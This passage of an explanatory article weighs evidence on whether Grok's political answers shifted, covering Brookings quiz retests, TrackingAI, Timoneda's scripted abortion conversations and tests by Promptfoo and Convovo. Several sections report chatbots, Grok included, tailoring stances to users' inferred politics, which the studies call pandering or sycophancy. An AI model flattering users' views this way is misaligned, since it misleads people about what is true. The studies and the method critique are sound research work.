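The fertility and violence examples are less open to this objection because Musk singled out the questions before Grok's answers changed. But his complaints may have attracted more attention when a change followed. To calculate how often a change followed his complaints, a researcher would need to list all of his complaints about Grok's answers, including those that led to nothing, and ask Grok each question repeatedly before and after.

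Grok may not repeat an answer, even a genuine one. In February 2025 Musk posted a screenshot in which Grok 3 called the tech news outlet The Information "garbage" and praised X as the place for "raw, unfiltered news". CJR's *On Musk, Grok, and the Press* reports that NBC News could not reproduce the answer. In NBC's tests, Grok repeatedly called The Information a "well-regarded tech news outlet". The AI critic Gary Marcus also got a much more conventional answer from Grok 3 in June, and concluded that the original seemed to be Musk's "fantasy".

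The failed attempts show that the answer was not typical, but they don't prove that Musk invented it. He may have given Grok earlier instructions that the screenshot did not show, or posted a rare reply. If Grok gave such an answer 5 percent of the time, ten independent attempts would all miss it about 60 percent of the time. NBC's attempts are more informative than Marcus's because they came within days of the screenshot, which left xAI less time to change the product.

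Grok could give conflicting replies about the same events. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab analyzed about 130,000 posts from the first days of the Israel–Iran war in June 2025 and reported that Grok gave inaccurate and conflicting verdicts (*Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, 2025). Anyone who compared one reply from that week with one from the next could easily have mistaken this inconsistency for a change in Grok over time.

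Other chatbots' answers also changed after complaints. The Washington Free Beacon's *'It Was a Fatal Right-Wing Terrorist Incident'* reports that Gemini and Perplexity described the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk as right-wing violence. Both gave different answers after the reporter contacted the companies, but Google said its engineers could not reproduce Gemini's original response. The article also cites a September 2025 study that found left-wing terrorism had outpaced right-wing terrorism in the United States that year, for the first time in three decades. A tester who repeats a question about recent political violence may therefore get a new answer because the evidence has changed.

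### Answers that continued to contradict Musk

Grok often criticized Musk before the July updates. In early 2025 Isaac Saul, founder of the news outlet Tangle, asked it to assess Musk's last 1,000 posts. Grok rated 48 percent true, 22 percent false and 30 percent misleading or ill-informed, according to Mediaite's *Elon Musk's AI Bot Grok Finds Over Half of His Tweets*. Grok could have made mistakes, so these figures are a poor measure of Musk's accuracy, but they show that its answers could be critical of him.

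Musk's complaint about Grok's answer on political violence did not immediately change the answer. When another user asked Grok whether it agreed with his criticism, it replied that it did not fully agree and defended its answer with the incident and death counts. It also rejected the claim that the left was "murderously violent", Gizmodo reported.

The Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, drawing on an essay by the philosopher Dan Williams, describes a study of Grok's fact-checks on X. Grok labeled Republicans' posts as misinformation more often than Democrats' posts, and its ratings roughly matched those of professional fact-checkers when it could search for information. This suggests that Grok did not simply adopt Republican views of what was true, and a result from many posts is more representative than a few screenshots. But it does not rule out a shift to the right, because Grok might have flagged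 Republicans' posts even more often before the updates.

Contradictions continued into late 2026. *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) describes an exchange that began on 8 November, when Musk asked Grok whether a meme playing down the Atlantic slave trade was true. Grok rated the meme "mostly accurate", although Landymore says it spread racist myths. Another user then asked whether Musk had been replying to a Nazi account. Grok said yes, citing the account's praise for Nazis, and later added that Musk had replied to the account and reposted it several times before.

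Grok embarrassed Musk in that exchange while largely endorsing a far-right meme, so criticism of Musk is not good evidence that its politics are independent of his. Such criticism does count against the idea that xAI had made Grok agree with him on everything. But these examples have the same selection problem as the answers that moved toward Musk, because both kinds of answer make news.

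## The Brookings retest with political quizzes

A quiz puts the same questions to every chatbot, so testers cannot select only the replies that make news. In late 2025, researchers at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots and compared the results with those David Rozado had obtained more than a year and a half earlier. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that Grok had moved clearly to the right on one quiz, while the other mainstream chatbots had not. The other quiz labeled Grok an "establishment liberal".

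### The quizzes and the procedure

The Political Compass Test is an online quiz of 62 statements on subjects from globalization to abortion. Test takers choose one of four answers to each, from strongly disagree to strongly agree, and receive an economic score (left to right) and a social score (libertarian to authoritarian). Both scores run from −10 to +10, with the left and libertarian ends negative. Each statement counts toward only one score, according to *LLM Political Bias Watcher*, a website that uses a reverse-engineered copy of the scoring.

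The Political Typology Quiz comes from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization. It has 16 questions, some about the political parties, and sorts people into groups ranging from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative".

Brookings tested five mainstream chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Llama, Gemini and Grok) and two from conservative social media companies, Gab's Arya and Truth Social's Truth Search. The researchers opened a new chat for every question so earlier answers could not influence later ones. They used Rozado's wording to ask for the chatbot's preferences and tell it to choose one of the listed options. If it refused, they repeated the instruction up to five times. They collected three responses to each question and entered the most frequent one into the quiz, or the middle one if all three differed.

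### What moved and what did not

Grok's Political Compass coordinates don't appear in the text of either Brookings' article or Rozado's paper. Brookings put its scores in an online dataset, and Rozado plotted Grok as a point on a chart, so the written accounts show which way Grok moved but not how far. The closest figures are the averages for all 24 chatbots tested in Rozado's *The political preferences of LLMs* (2024), which were −3.69 on the economic scale and −4.19 on the social scale. Grok was also left of center in that study, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's chatbot Grok leans much further to the left*.

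Brookings does not report that Grok crossed the middle of the scale. Grok could have moved a long way right and still been on the left, for example by going from −5 to −1. If so, the results of the two quizzes would not conflict about where Grok stood.

Arya, one of the two conservative chatbots tested, was the most conservative on both Political Compass scores and landed in the group furthest to the right on Pew's quiz. Grok's liberal label on Pew's quiz therefore isn't the result of the quiz labeling every chatbot liberal. Truth Search, the other conservative chatbot, came out on the left of both quizzes despite citing conservative sources.

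Brookings found no meaningful move to the right among the mainstream chatbots other than Grok. But it had almost no answers to compare for Gemini, which consistently refused to choose. A Gemini model that Rozado had tested through the API failed to give a usable answer less than 1 percent of the time. Some of that difference may come from the interface, since Brookings used the free consumer version. Even so, going from answering nearly every question to answering almost none is a large change, and a left–right score does not measure it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released on 29 September 2025, also refused far more often than the version before it. The evidence that other chatbots did not shift politically therefore comes mostly from ChatGPT, Llama and the older Claude.

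Brookings attributes Grok's shift to fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) but did not test that explanation. It also notes that the shift is consistent with the New York Times analysis, which it describes as comparing the May and July versions. If that description is right, the rightward moves the Times counted were changes since May, so they don't include any recovery from the brief leftward swing in July.

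### How closely the two tests match

Brookings copied Rozado's wording but not the whole procedure.

| | Rozado, December 2023 to January 2024 | Brookings, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Version of Grok | An early Grok in "regular mode" | Paid version, release not named |
| Wording around each question | Drawn at random from 18 openings and 28 endings | The same opening and ending each time |
| Repetition | Ten complete runs, with the scores averaged | Three responses per question, with the most frequent entered |
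| After a refusal | Up to ten attempts | Up to five reminders |

Rozado tested some models through the API and others through their websites, and almost certainly tested Grok through the consumer product. Knight (2023) reported in Wired that Rozado had used an X subscription for an earlier test that December, and the chart legends in Rozado's preprint specify "regular mode", the consumer product's alternative to the more provocative "fun mode". Brookings also used ordinary chat windows, with Grok's memory of earlier conversations turned off where possible. Both tests therefore measured roughly what a paying user would have seen, including the effect of the system prompt. By late 2025 the paid product most likely ran Grok 4 or a variant of it.

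The phrasing of a request can move Grok's score without any change to Grok. After Rozado posted the first Political Compass result in December 2023, xAI's Igor Babuschkin suggested asking Grok to explain its answers. Rozado did so, and Grok scored closer to the center. RT, a Russian state outlet, reported this in *Musk’s AI as ‘far left’ as ChatGPT*, and Knight's account supports it. A tester who had asked for explanations only the second time would have recorded a rightward shift within days.

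Newer models are sensitive to wording too. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) found that the measured stance of both Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.4 mini was affected by whether prompts came from a fixed template or were written by a language model. Brookings used a single wording where Rozado had varied it, so wording could account for part of Grok's shift, but it is unlikely to account for all of it. When Rozado repeated the 2024 tests without the ending that told the model to choose, with longer answers and less randomness, the political results hardly changed. A wording effect would also probably have moved some of the other chatbots, and Brookings found no such movement.

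### What the most frequent answer hides

Taking the most frequent of three responses removes some accidental answers, but it also hides changes in how often Grok gives each answer. Suppose Grok once agreed with a statement 95 percent of the time and now agrees 65 percent of the time, disagreeing otherwise. The most frequent of three responses will still be "agree" about 72 percent of the time, so the answer entered in the quiz will usually stay the same. Rozado's method, which averages ten complete runs, would be more likely to detect the change.

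The rule can also make an unchanged chatbot appear to change. If Grok agrees with a statement 55 percent of the time, the answers entered in two tests under this rule will differ about 49 percent of the time.

Much of this variation cancels out across a whole quiz. Rozado measured how much each model's scores varied over ten runs of the same test, and for a typical chatbot the standard deviation was 6.7 percent of the average score. For a model averaging −4 on the Political Compass, that would be a standard deviation of about 0.27 points. If Grok was that consistent in late 2025, a shift of two or three points would be far too large to attribute to chance. But Grok may have been less consistent, because chatbots differ widely. Arya's three responses, for example, disagreed on 42.5 percent of the questions.

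A left-leaning chatbot could appear to move right simply because its answers became less consistent. Rozado found that random answers to the quizzes scored near the center, as did the confused answers of base models, which have not yet been trained to act as chatbots. A model with moderate opinions can also get the same score as one with strong opinions on both sides. Brookings acknowledges that its rule obscures this kind of inconsistency. A reader would need all three of Grok's responses to each question to tell these cases apart.

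### When Grok moved

Between Rozado's test and the Brookings test, xAI released Grok 2, Grok 3 and Grok 4 and repeatedly rewrote the system prompt. Comparing two tests so far apart can show that the product changed, but not when. Musk promised in December 2023 to move Grok toward neutrality, so some of the shift could have happened long before his complaints in the summer of 2025.

Rozado's own later work suggests that some of it did. On 22 April 2025, Rozado reported in the newsletter *Rozado's Visual Analytics* on giving four popular political tests to the leading models of the time. Most still leaned left, but Grok 3 appeared closer to the center when Rozado averaged the four tests (*New results of state of the art LLMs*). That was more than three weeks before the 16 May prompt, the first for which the Times reported results.

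The Brookings update compares Grok 3 with other models and gives no figures in its text, so it does not show how far Grok itself had moved. Suppose Grok scored −5 in January 2024, −2 in April 2025 and −1 in late 2025. Three of the four points of movement would then predate the changes that followed Musk's complaints. If the April score were −4 instead, three of the four points would have come after April. The Brookings comparison would be the same in both cases, so it is weak evidence about the July updates in particular, even though the article illustrates the shift with Musk's July complaint about the greatest threat to Western civilization.

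### How two quizzes can disagree about one chatbot

Part of the apparent conflict disappears because Brookings used the Political Compass to measure Grok's change since 2024, but used Pew's quiz only to measure its position in 2025. There is some evidence of Grok's earlier position on Pew's quiz. RT reported that in December 2023 Grok came out as an "establishment liberal" on one of Rozado's other quizzes, the same label Brookings obtained about two years later. Mowshowitz (2024), in *How Chatbots became Political*, reported that Rozado's study had classed Grok's fun mode as a "Democratic Mainstay", another of Pew's labels and also on the left. Grok may therefore not have moved on this quiz, or may have moved without leaving its group.

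The Political Compass also contains statements that many American liberals would reject. In December 2023 Grok agreed with "From each according to his ability, to each according to his need" and with the idea that land shouldn't be a commodity. It strongly disagreed that freer markets make people freer. If a later version reversed those three answers, its economic score would move right, but it could still give the answers on American policy that Pew associates with establishment liberals. Grok would then have moved from the far left of the scale toward the center-left.

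Another possibility is that Grok moved in different directions on different subjects, as the Times found. The Political Compass scores economic and social opinions separately, whereas Pew's quiz combines all the answers into one label. If, for example, Grok's economic score rose from −4 to +2 while its social score fell from −4 to −6, an equally weighted average of the two would move only from −4 to −2 and stay on the left, even though the economic score had crossed to the right. Brookings does not say in its text which of the two scores moved, so this is only a guess. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) mapped 33 models on the Political Compass and other measures and concluded that a single scale is not enough to describe a model's politics.

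Pew's quiz is also short, so each answer affects the result more. Chatbots tend to avoid its most partisan question, which asks for a rating of Democrats and Republicans from 0 to 100. Nearly every chatbot in the Brookings test gave both parties 50 or did not answer, while Arya gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70. When a chatbot avoids this question, the quiz loses information that would help place a human respondent.

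Political quizzes have also disagreed about other chatbots. The 2023 study *Revisiting the political biases of ChatGPT* gave ChatGPT several quizzes. One placed it almost exactly in the center, at 2.8 percent right-wing, while the Political Compass placed it 30 percent to the left. In Rozado's 2024 study, most of the 11 tests put the chatbots left of center, but the Nolan Test classed most of them as centrist, which Rozado could not explain. Rozado agreed in December 2023 that the Political Compass showed Grok further left than some of the other tests did, according to a news report reproduced in *David Rozado* (2023). If the Political Compass exaggerated how far left Grok began, it may also have exaggerated the later move.

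For reasons like these, Rozado's 2025 Manhattan Institute report, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, combined political quizzes with three other methods in a single index. Brookings also calls the quizzes an imperfect proxy, but it chose them partly because earlier researchers had used them, which made a comparison with 2024 possible.

### TrackingAI's daily tests

Frequent tests with the same quiz could show when Grok's answers changed. The television producer Maxim Lott created the website TrackingAI in 2023 to run such tests. Rozado's work inspired him, but he thought single tests were not enough for chatbots whose answers keep changing. The site gives many chatbots the Political Compass Test every day and publishes their answers and scores. The questions have stayed the same for decades, so a January result and an August result come from the same quiz.

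TrackingAI's prompt gives the four choices and encourages the chatbot to justify its answer in two to five sentences. Rozado's experience in 2023 suggests that asking for reasons may move Grok's answers closer to the center, so TrackingAI's scores are not directly comparable with Rozado's or Brookings's. They can still show change over time if the prompt stays the same.

The way the site handles refusals could make a change in Grok's answers show up late. If a chatbot refuses a question ten times, the site scores it on the last answer it gave. If Grok agreed with a statement in June and refused to discuss it from July onward, its score would still count the June answer, even if the model was new. According to Lott's *About TrackingAI*, the site labels such answers, so a researcher working from the individual records could exclude them.

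The site also displays monthly averages, but these would be of little use for July 2025 because one average would mix several versions of Grok. The daily results would be more informative, provided that Lott's tests used the same product that xAI was editing.

Grok's 2025 scores on TrackingAI cannot be recovered from the site's text, which gives no figures for Grok. The scores appear in interactive charts. The only indirect evidence is a comment on the 2026 essay *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, in which a reader wrote that every model "except one release of Grok" scores on the left of the Political Compass on both economic and social issues. The commenter names neither the release nor the source of the scores. That release could also have been on the right on only one of the two scales, so the comment does not establish when Grok crossed the center or whether it stayed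 there.

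## Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 compared: who gets an answer, and which answer

Brookings and TrackingAI gave Grok quiz questions without telling it anything about the user. People who discuss politics with a chatbot often reveal some of their own views first, which can affect the reply. Joan Timoneda, a political scientist at Purdue University, accounted for this in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, published in September 2026. Part of the study compares Grok 3 with Grok 4.3, only on whether abortion should be legal. When Grok 3 took a position, it tended to agree with users on both sides. Grok 4.3 still agreed with conservatives but no longer with strongly liberal users.

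### The scripted conversations

Timoneda wrote scripts for five users, ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, and ran each script 50 times with each model through the API, for a total of 250 conversations per model. The Grok 3 conversations date from early February 2026 and the Grok 4.3 conversations from July.

Each user sends seven messages before asking the question: a greeting, a mention of the next election, three messages about abortion, a summary, and a thank-you. No user names a party. The strongly liberal user wants abortion to be legal, "full stop", and the strongly conservative user wants a ban without exceptions. The moderately liberal user would keep abortion legal up to a cutoff, with some requirements, while the moderately conservative user wants more restrictions but not a complete ban. The fifth user is undecided.

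All five then use identical words to ask whether abortion should be legal and to press twice for a direct reply. If Grok's replies to two users differ by more than chance, the earlier part of the conversation must be the cause.

An AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, assessed all three replies from each conversation, or 750 per model. It first classified whether each reply took a position. A reply that described both sides without endorsing either counted as a refusal, but one that endorsed a compromise counted as an answer. The judge then scored the answers from 0 (abortion should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), with 5 meaning legal with meaningful limits. The judge was given only the reply, so the user's opinions could not directly influence the score.

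### What each user was told

| User | Grok 3: answers in 150 replies | Grok 3: average stance | Grok 4.3: answers in 150 replies | Grok 4.3: average stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 34 (23%) | 9.24 | 44 (29%) | 4.41 |
| Moderately liberal | 44 (29%) | 5.05 | 22 (15%) | 5.05 |
| Undecided | 0 | No answers | 10 (7%) | 3.30 |
| Moderately conservative | 20 (13%) | 1.90 | 50 (33%) | 3.58 |
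| Strongly conservative | 2 (1%) | 0.00 | 24 (16%) | 0.83 |

The largest change was for strongly liberal users. When Grok 3 answered them at all, its answer was that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases. Grok 4.3's answers to them were slightly more restrictive than the middle position. Grok 4.3 correctly identified these users as liberal, placing them at 9.78 on average when they later asked it to rate them on a scale from 0 (conservative) to 10 (liberal).

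The results for the two moderate users don't fit a simple move to the right. The moderately liberal user's own view is close to a 5 on the judge's scale, so an average of 5.05 means that both models agreed with this user, though Grok 4.3 answered half as often. For the moderately conservative user, the answers moved left, from an average of 1.90 with Grok 3 to 3.58 with Grok 4.3. This user's own view would score about 3 or 4, so Grok 3's answers were well to the right of the user and Grok 4.3's were about where the user stood.

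The models also differed in when they answered. Grok 3 took a position on the first asking in only three of 250 conversations, compared with 33 for Grok 4.3. After the second press, the totals were almost equal, at 84 and 82, but the answers went to different users. Grok 3 answered 62 of the 100 liberals and 22 of the 100 conservatives at that point, while Grok 4.3 answered 30 of the liberals and 47 of the conservatives. If the models had the same underlying answer rates, the drop among liberals and the rise among conservatives would each occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. This shift is probably the firmest result in the comparison, because it doesn't depend on how the judge scored anyone's stance.

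Timoneda uses the term "speech regime" for the pattern of whom a system answers and what it tells them, and sorts these regimes into five types. He classes both Grok models as "conditional engagers", which refuse most of the time but adapt their answers to the user when they do reply. The types are too broad to capture the change between the two models.

Grok 4.3's replies already showed a political leaning before the user asked the question. In a separate analysis, two AI judges scored the replies to the users' opening statements. By the time strongly liberal users summed up their position, Grok 4.3's replies averaged 3.49, meaning it was arguing for restrictions. None of the five other companies' models in the study argued against the user in this way. Timoneda reports no such scores for Grok 3, so it is unclear whether this behavior is new.

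### How an average hides the change

Researchers often score a refusal as 5, the middle of the scale. There is a case for this, since a reader who gets both sides of an argument may think the chatbot is neutral. But a 5 on this scale also means that abortion should be legal with limits, and a chatbot that declines to answer has not taken that position.

The effect on the average is easy to work out. Let a be the answer rate and s the average stance of the real answers. A share a of the replies then averages s, and the remaining share, 1 − a, scores 5:

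average = a × s + (1 − a) × 5 = 5 + a(s − 5)

The formula shrinks the distance between the average real answer and the middle of the scale in proportion to the answer rate. For strongly liberal users, Grok 3's answer rate of 0.23 and average answer of 9.24 give an overall average of about 5.98. Grok 4.3's answer rate of 0.29 and average answer of 4.41 give about 4.83. The overall average therefore falls by about 1.1 points, although the average answer falls by 4.8.

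For moderately conservative users, the averages for the two models are nearly the same, at about 4.6 and 4.5, because two changes offset each other. Grok 4.3 answered these users two and a half times as often as Grok 3 did, which moved the average away from 5, but its answers were milder, which moved it back. Someone who saw only the averages would miss both changes.

Across all 750 replies, the average fell only from 5.10 to 4.72. Without the refusals, it fell from about 5.7 to 3.6. Even this larger drop is hard to interpret, because it depends on which users got answers as well as on what Grok told them.

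Scoring refusals as 5 can also create a difference that isn't in the answers. Timoneda ran similar conversations about climate change, and Google's Gemma refused to take a position in nearly half of its replies to skeptics. When it did answer them, it mostly stated the scientific consensus. Scoring the refusals as 5 makes Gemma appear to adapt its answers to the user more than three times as strongly as it did. A published average is therefore of limited use without the answer rate, which the accounts of the New York Times test don't include.

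### How strong the evidence is

Some groups in the table are very small. The claim that Grok 3 accommodated conservatives rests on 22 answers, all given after the second press and 20 of them to the moderate user. Grok 3 gave strongly conservative users only two answers, so the table shows that Grok 4.3 answered them more often, but not whether the content of the answers changed.

The result for strongly liberal users is more reliable, although it rests on 34 and 44 answers, some of which come from the same conversations. A stricter check, using only the replies to the second press, one per conversation, leaves 28 answers from Grok 3, averaging 9.18, and 15 from Grok 4.3, averaging 3.93. Even if the scores varied as much as a scale from 0 to 10 allows, the gap would be more than three times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference).

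Another possible explanation for Grok 4.3's lower average is that it answered some conversations Grok 3 would have refused. It gave strongly liberal users ten more answers than Grok 3 did. Even if all ten had scored 0, the other 34 would average 5.7, which is 3.5 points below Grok 3's average.

Relying on a single judge is a weakness, but probably not a serious one here. Timoneda checked the judge, GPT-5.5, against hand-scored answers from an earlier OpenAI model, and its scores were within one point of the hand scores on 79 percent of them. The earlier model never argued for restricting abortion, so the check didn't cover the lower half of the scale, where most of Grok 4.3's answers to conservatives fall. However, a second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, also scored the July replies. Averaging the two judges' scores makes Grok 4.3 look slightly more conservative, with a stance of about 4 for strongly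 liberal users and 0.1 for strongly conservative ones.

The February conversations came from an archive of earlier work and were not part of the preregistration, the public plan that Timoneda filed in July before collecting the main data. Preregistration makes it harder for a researcher to pick out a striking comparison after seeing the results, and this comparison lacks that protection. But the scripts were the same in both months, which limits how much choices made afterward could have affected the result.

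The archive also contains no conversations in which the user asks the question without first revealing an opinion, so there is no baseline for Grok 3. In July, Grok 4.3 refused 98 percent of the time when a user who had revealed no opinion first asked the question. A standard test that used the question once, with no introduction, would therefore have revealed almost nothing about Grok 4.3's position on abortion.

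Nor did Timoneda report an earlier release of any other company's model, so the change may not be specific to Grok.

Nobody can fill these gaps by questioning Grok 3 again. According to xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026*, the company withdrew the model from the API on that date and now sends requests for "grok-3" to Grok 4.3 with its reasoning turned off, so rerunning the February script under the old name would test the newer model. Other judges can still rescore Grok 3's replies from the saved conversations.

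In its retirement notice, xAI treats Grok 3 as a model that does not reason before it replies, whereas Grok 4.3 has several levels of reasoning. Timoneda used the default settings, and if those included some reasoning, the reasoning could account for part of the change between the two tests.

### Beyond abortion

The comparison between the two models covers only one topic, though Timoneda tested Grok 4.3, but not Grok 3, on others. On independence for Catalonia, Grok 4.3 took a position in 56 percent of replies to strong supporters of Spanish unity and 5 percent of replies to strong supporters of independence. On climate change, where 10 is the scientific consensus, it scored 9.64 with users who had revealed no opinion and 6.78 with strong skeptics. For four of the other models, the score differed by less than 0.2 points between the strongest skeptics and the users who most firmly accepted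 the science.

Users' apparent politics also affected Grok 4.3's answers on a new subject. At the end of the abortion conversations, users asked whether people should have free access to guns. Among answers that took a position, 35 percent of those given to strongly conservative users were a bare "Yes", compared with none of those given to either group of liberal users. These results make it less likely that the abortion pattern was peculiar to one question, but they only show how Grok 4.3 answered at the time of testing.

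A general reluctance to flatter people doesn't explain the treatment of strong liberals either. In a deliberately trivial test, Grok 4.3 readily agreed with people who loved pineapple on pizza and with people who hated it. Its answers to the two groups differed by more than eight points out of ten.

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) also found, in *AI Pandering*, that chatbots adapt to a user's politics. They had an AI model play users with five political outlooks in long conversations with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines. The chatbots moved toward the user's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations. The researchers collected their data in January and February 2026, around the time of the Grok 3 conversations, in which that model also agreed with users on both sides.

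Chatbots that nobody has tried to make conservative can adapt more to conservative users than to progressive ones. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested six models, none of them Grok, on 500 survey questions that sharply divide Democrats and Republicans. When given no information about the person asking, the models answered more like Democrats than Republicans on 70 to 77 percent of the questions. That figure fell to between 14 and 43 percent when the person claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to between 85 and 93 percent when the person claimed to be a progressive Democrat. On the paper's main measure, the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left.

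Their explanation is that the models already assume the person asking wants a liberal answer, so a user's claim to be liberal adds little information. That does not explain Grok 4.3's answers on abortion, which averaged 4.41 for strongly liberal users despite having plenty of room to move toward 10.

Not all studies find that conservatives get more agreement. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) found that when users argued for a conservative position, models adopted it 37 percent of the time if the user was on the left, but 11 percent if the user was on the radical right. Users in these debates tried to persuade the model, whereas users in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment only stated who they were.

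Because Grok's answers depend on the user, a new release could score differently on a quiz if it infers that a different kind of user is giving it, even if its answers to each kind of user haven't changed.

### Drift after 2025, and the question of intent

The tests date from February and July 2026, but the change itself could be older. SpaceXSI's *Release Notes* show that Grok 3 reached the API on 3 April 2025, before most of the events that the Times and Brookings studied. Grok 4 followed in July 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast in November and Grok 4.20 in March 2026. Any of these, or Grok 4.3 itself, could have been the first model whose answers on abortion no longer agreed with those of strong liberals. If it was Grok 4, the change happened in the summer of 2025 and Timoneda only recorded it later. xAI withdrew Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast from the API on the same day as Grok 3, so nobody can now test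 them there.

The result also seems to contradict the leftward movement on abortion that FlowingData quoted from the Times analysis, but both findings could be true. The Times compared system prompts and told Grok nothing about the user, while Timoneda compared two models, possibly without those prompts. Grok's answers on abortion may have moved left under one set of instructions and later moved right for some users with a new model, or they may have moved in different directions for different users all along.

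SpaceXSI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, six days after Timoneda fixed the list of models to test, and had released Grok 4.6 and 4.7 by late September. The July results for Grok 4.3 may not apply to these later models.

Musk was advertising Grok's politics between the two tests. On 2 March 2026, Miller (2026), in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*, quoted a post in which Musk called Grok 4.20 "BASED". But Timoneda cautions that an outsider cannot tell whether xAI intended the change on abortion or it was a side effect of other training decisions. For example, xAI could have rewarded answers that sounded less liberal, or trained Grok to challenge users more often with examples that mostly challenged liberals. Both could produce the same replies to strongly liberal users, and telling them apart would require xAI's training records.

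## Why tests of Grok at one moment disagree

Timoneda could compare Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 because both models had answered the same scripts. Most published tests of Grok cover a single moment, and each uses its own questions and scoring. Of five such tests made between July 2025 and October 2026, two placed Grok on the left, two placed it on the right, and one did not measure left-right position.

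The earliest of these tests is Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, from July 2025. Promptfoo makes software for testing AI models and used it to run the experiment. Grok 4 and three other models had to agree or disagree with 2,500 political statements, and an AI judge rated each reply from 0 (strongly right-wing) to 1 (strongly left-wing).

Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* instead uses pairs of requests. One request in each pair asks for help with a political position, and the other asks for the same help with the opposite position. An AI judge then decides whether the two replies are equally helpful.

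*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put Grok 4.1 and seven other models through 20 role-play scenarios on topics such as a union drive or a carbon tax. Each scenario had four stages, with growing pressure to take a side. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports the results of a June 2026 Washington Post test of several models, including Grok. Researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford had written the test questions to resemble what people ask chatbots. According to The Decoder, the Grok version was 4.3.

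In the latest test, a research team called Convovo asked Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in the 2026 US elections. IBTimes UK reports the main result in *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026).

| Test | Version | What Grok had to do | Result | Side of center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo, July 2025 | Grok 4 | Agree or disagree in one sentence | 0.655, where 0.5 is the center and 1 is left | Left |
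| Anthropic, 2025 | Grok 4 | Help with both sides of an argument | Equally helpful in 96% of pairs | Not measured |
| Khetan and Khetan, 2026 | Grok 4.1 | Make decisions in a role-play | −7.81, where 0 is the center and −100 is right | Slightly right |
| Schaul, June 2026 | Grok 4.3 | Answer in 30 words | More left-only than right-only answers | Left |
| Convovo, October 2026 | Grok 4.7 | Name one candidate | Republican in 92% of two-party choices | Right |

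### Forced choices and free replies

Promptfoo told the models to take a definite stance and "not hedge, equivocate, or claim neutrality". Convovo told them to name one candidate rather than evade the question or just describe both sides. Anthropic's test needed no such instruction, because each request stated which position to argue.

This difference is enough to reconcile the two results for Grok 4. A model can write equally good essays for and against stricter gun laws and still choose the stricter laws whenever it has to pick. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports scores of 96 percent for Grok 4 and 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Grok 4 could get that score and still lean left. The score also doesn't show which side got better help in the other 4 percent of pairs, and it could have been the same side every time.

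A forced choice records which way a model leans but not how strongly. A slight preference for the Republican in nearly every race could give Grok 4.7 the same 92 percent as a strong preference would.

The percentage also leaves out the answers in which Grok did not choose. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese report based on Convovo's published data and code, gives the full counts. Convovo asked Grok about each of 479 races three times, for 1,437 answers. Grok refused 375 times, chose a Republican 952 times and a Democrat 86 times, and named someone else in the remaining 24 answers. Republicans therefore received 92 percent of the two-party choices but 66 percent of all answers. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97 percent of its two-party answers.

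These results came through the API. When Convovo put the same question to the ChatGPT and Grok apps, both refused to answer. One possible reason for Grok's refusal is a line in xAI's published prompt, quoted by Khetan and Khetan, that allows Grok to ignore a user's restrictions if a subjective political question forces a certain format or a partisan response. A forced-choice test through the API may therefore measure answers that xAI's prompt allows the Grok app to withhold.

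Two studies of ChatGPT models allow a comparison between forced answers and ordinary use. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers had 160 Americans ask election questions in their own ChatGPT accounts just before the midterms. AI judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. In Convovo's test, which forced answers, GPT-6.1 Sol named a candidate 78 percent of the time. The products and the questions differed, but forced answers are a poor guide to what most users see.

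### What Promptfoo's scores measure

Promptfoo's main result is reasonably solid for the 2,500 statements it used. Grok's average of 0.655 is too far from 0.5 to be explained by chance. GPT-4.1 scored 0.745, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.718 and Claude Opus 4 0.646. Promptfoo calls Claude the most centrist of the four, but it differs from Grok by only 0.009, which is less than the standard error of the difference even if all 2,500 statements were independent. The statements were not independent, because Promptfoo used software to generate most of them from a few initial examples.

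The claim that Grok is "politically bipolar" is weaker. Promptfoo classed 67.9 percent of Grok's answers as extreme, compared with 57.8 percent for Gemini and 38.7 percent for Claude. It describes these as answers in the "strongly" left or right categories, but its cutoffs, 0.83 and 0.17, also include answers that the judge rated simply "left-wing" or "right-wing". Four of the seven points on the scale therefore count as extreme. For example, Gemini's reply that free-market capitalism is not the best way to lift people out of poverty scored 0.83, so a plain disagreement was counted as extreme. Grok did give more such answers than the other models, but the 67.9 percent includes answers that are not from the political fringes.

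Promptfoo also cites answers in which Grok seemed to contradict itself. Grok strongly agreed that corporate tax rates should be lower, which scored 0, and that companies should share their profits with workers, which scored 1. Another possible explanation is that Grok tends to agree with whatever statement it receives. A chatbot that strongly agreed with everything would score 1 on every left-wing statement and 0 on every right-wing one, so its average would equal the share of left-wing statements. If 65.5 percent of the statements leaned left, that chatbot would match Grok's average without having any consistent politics.

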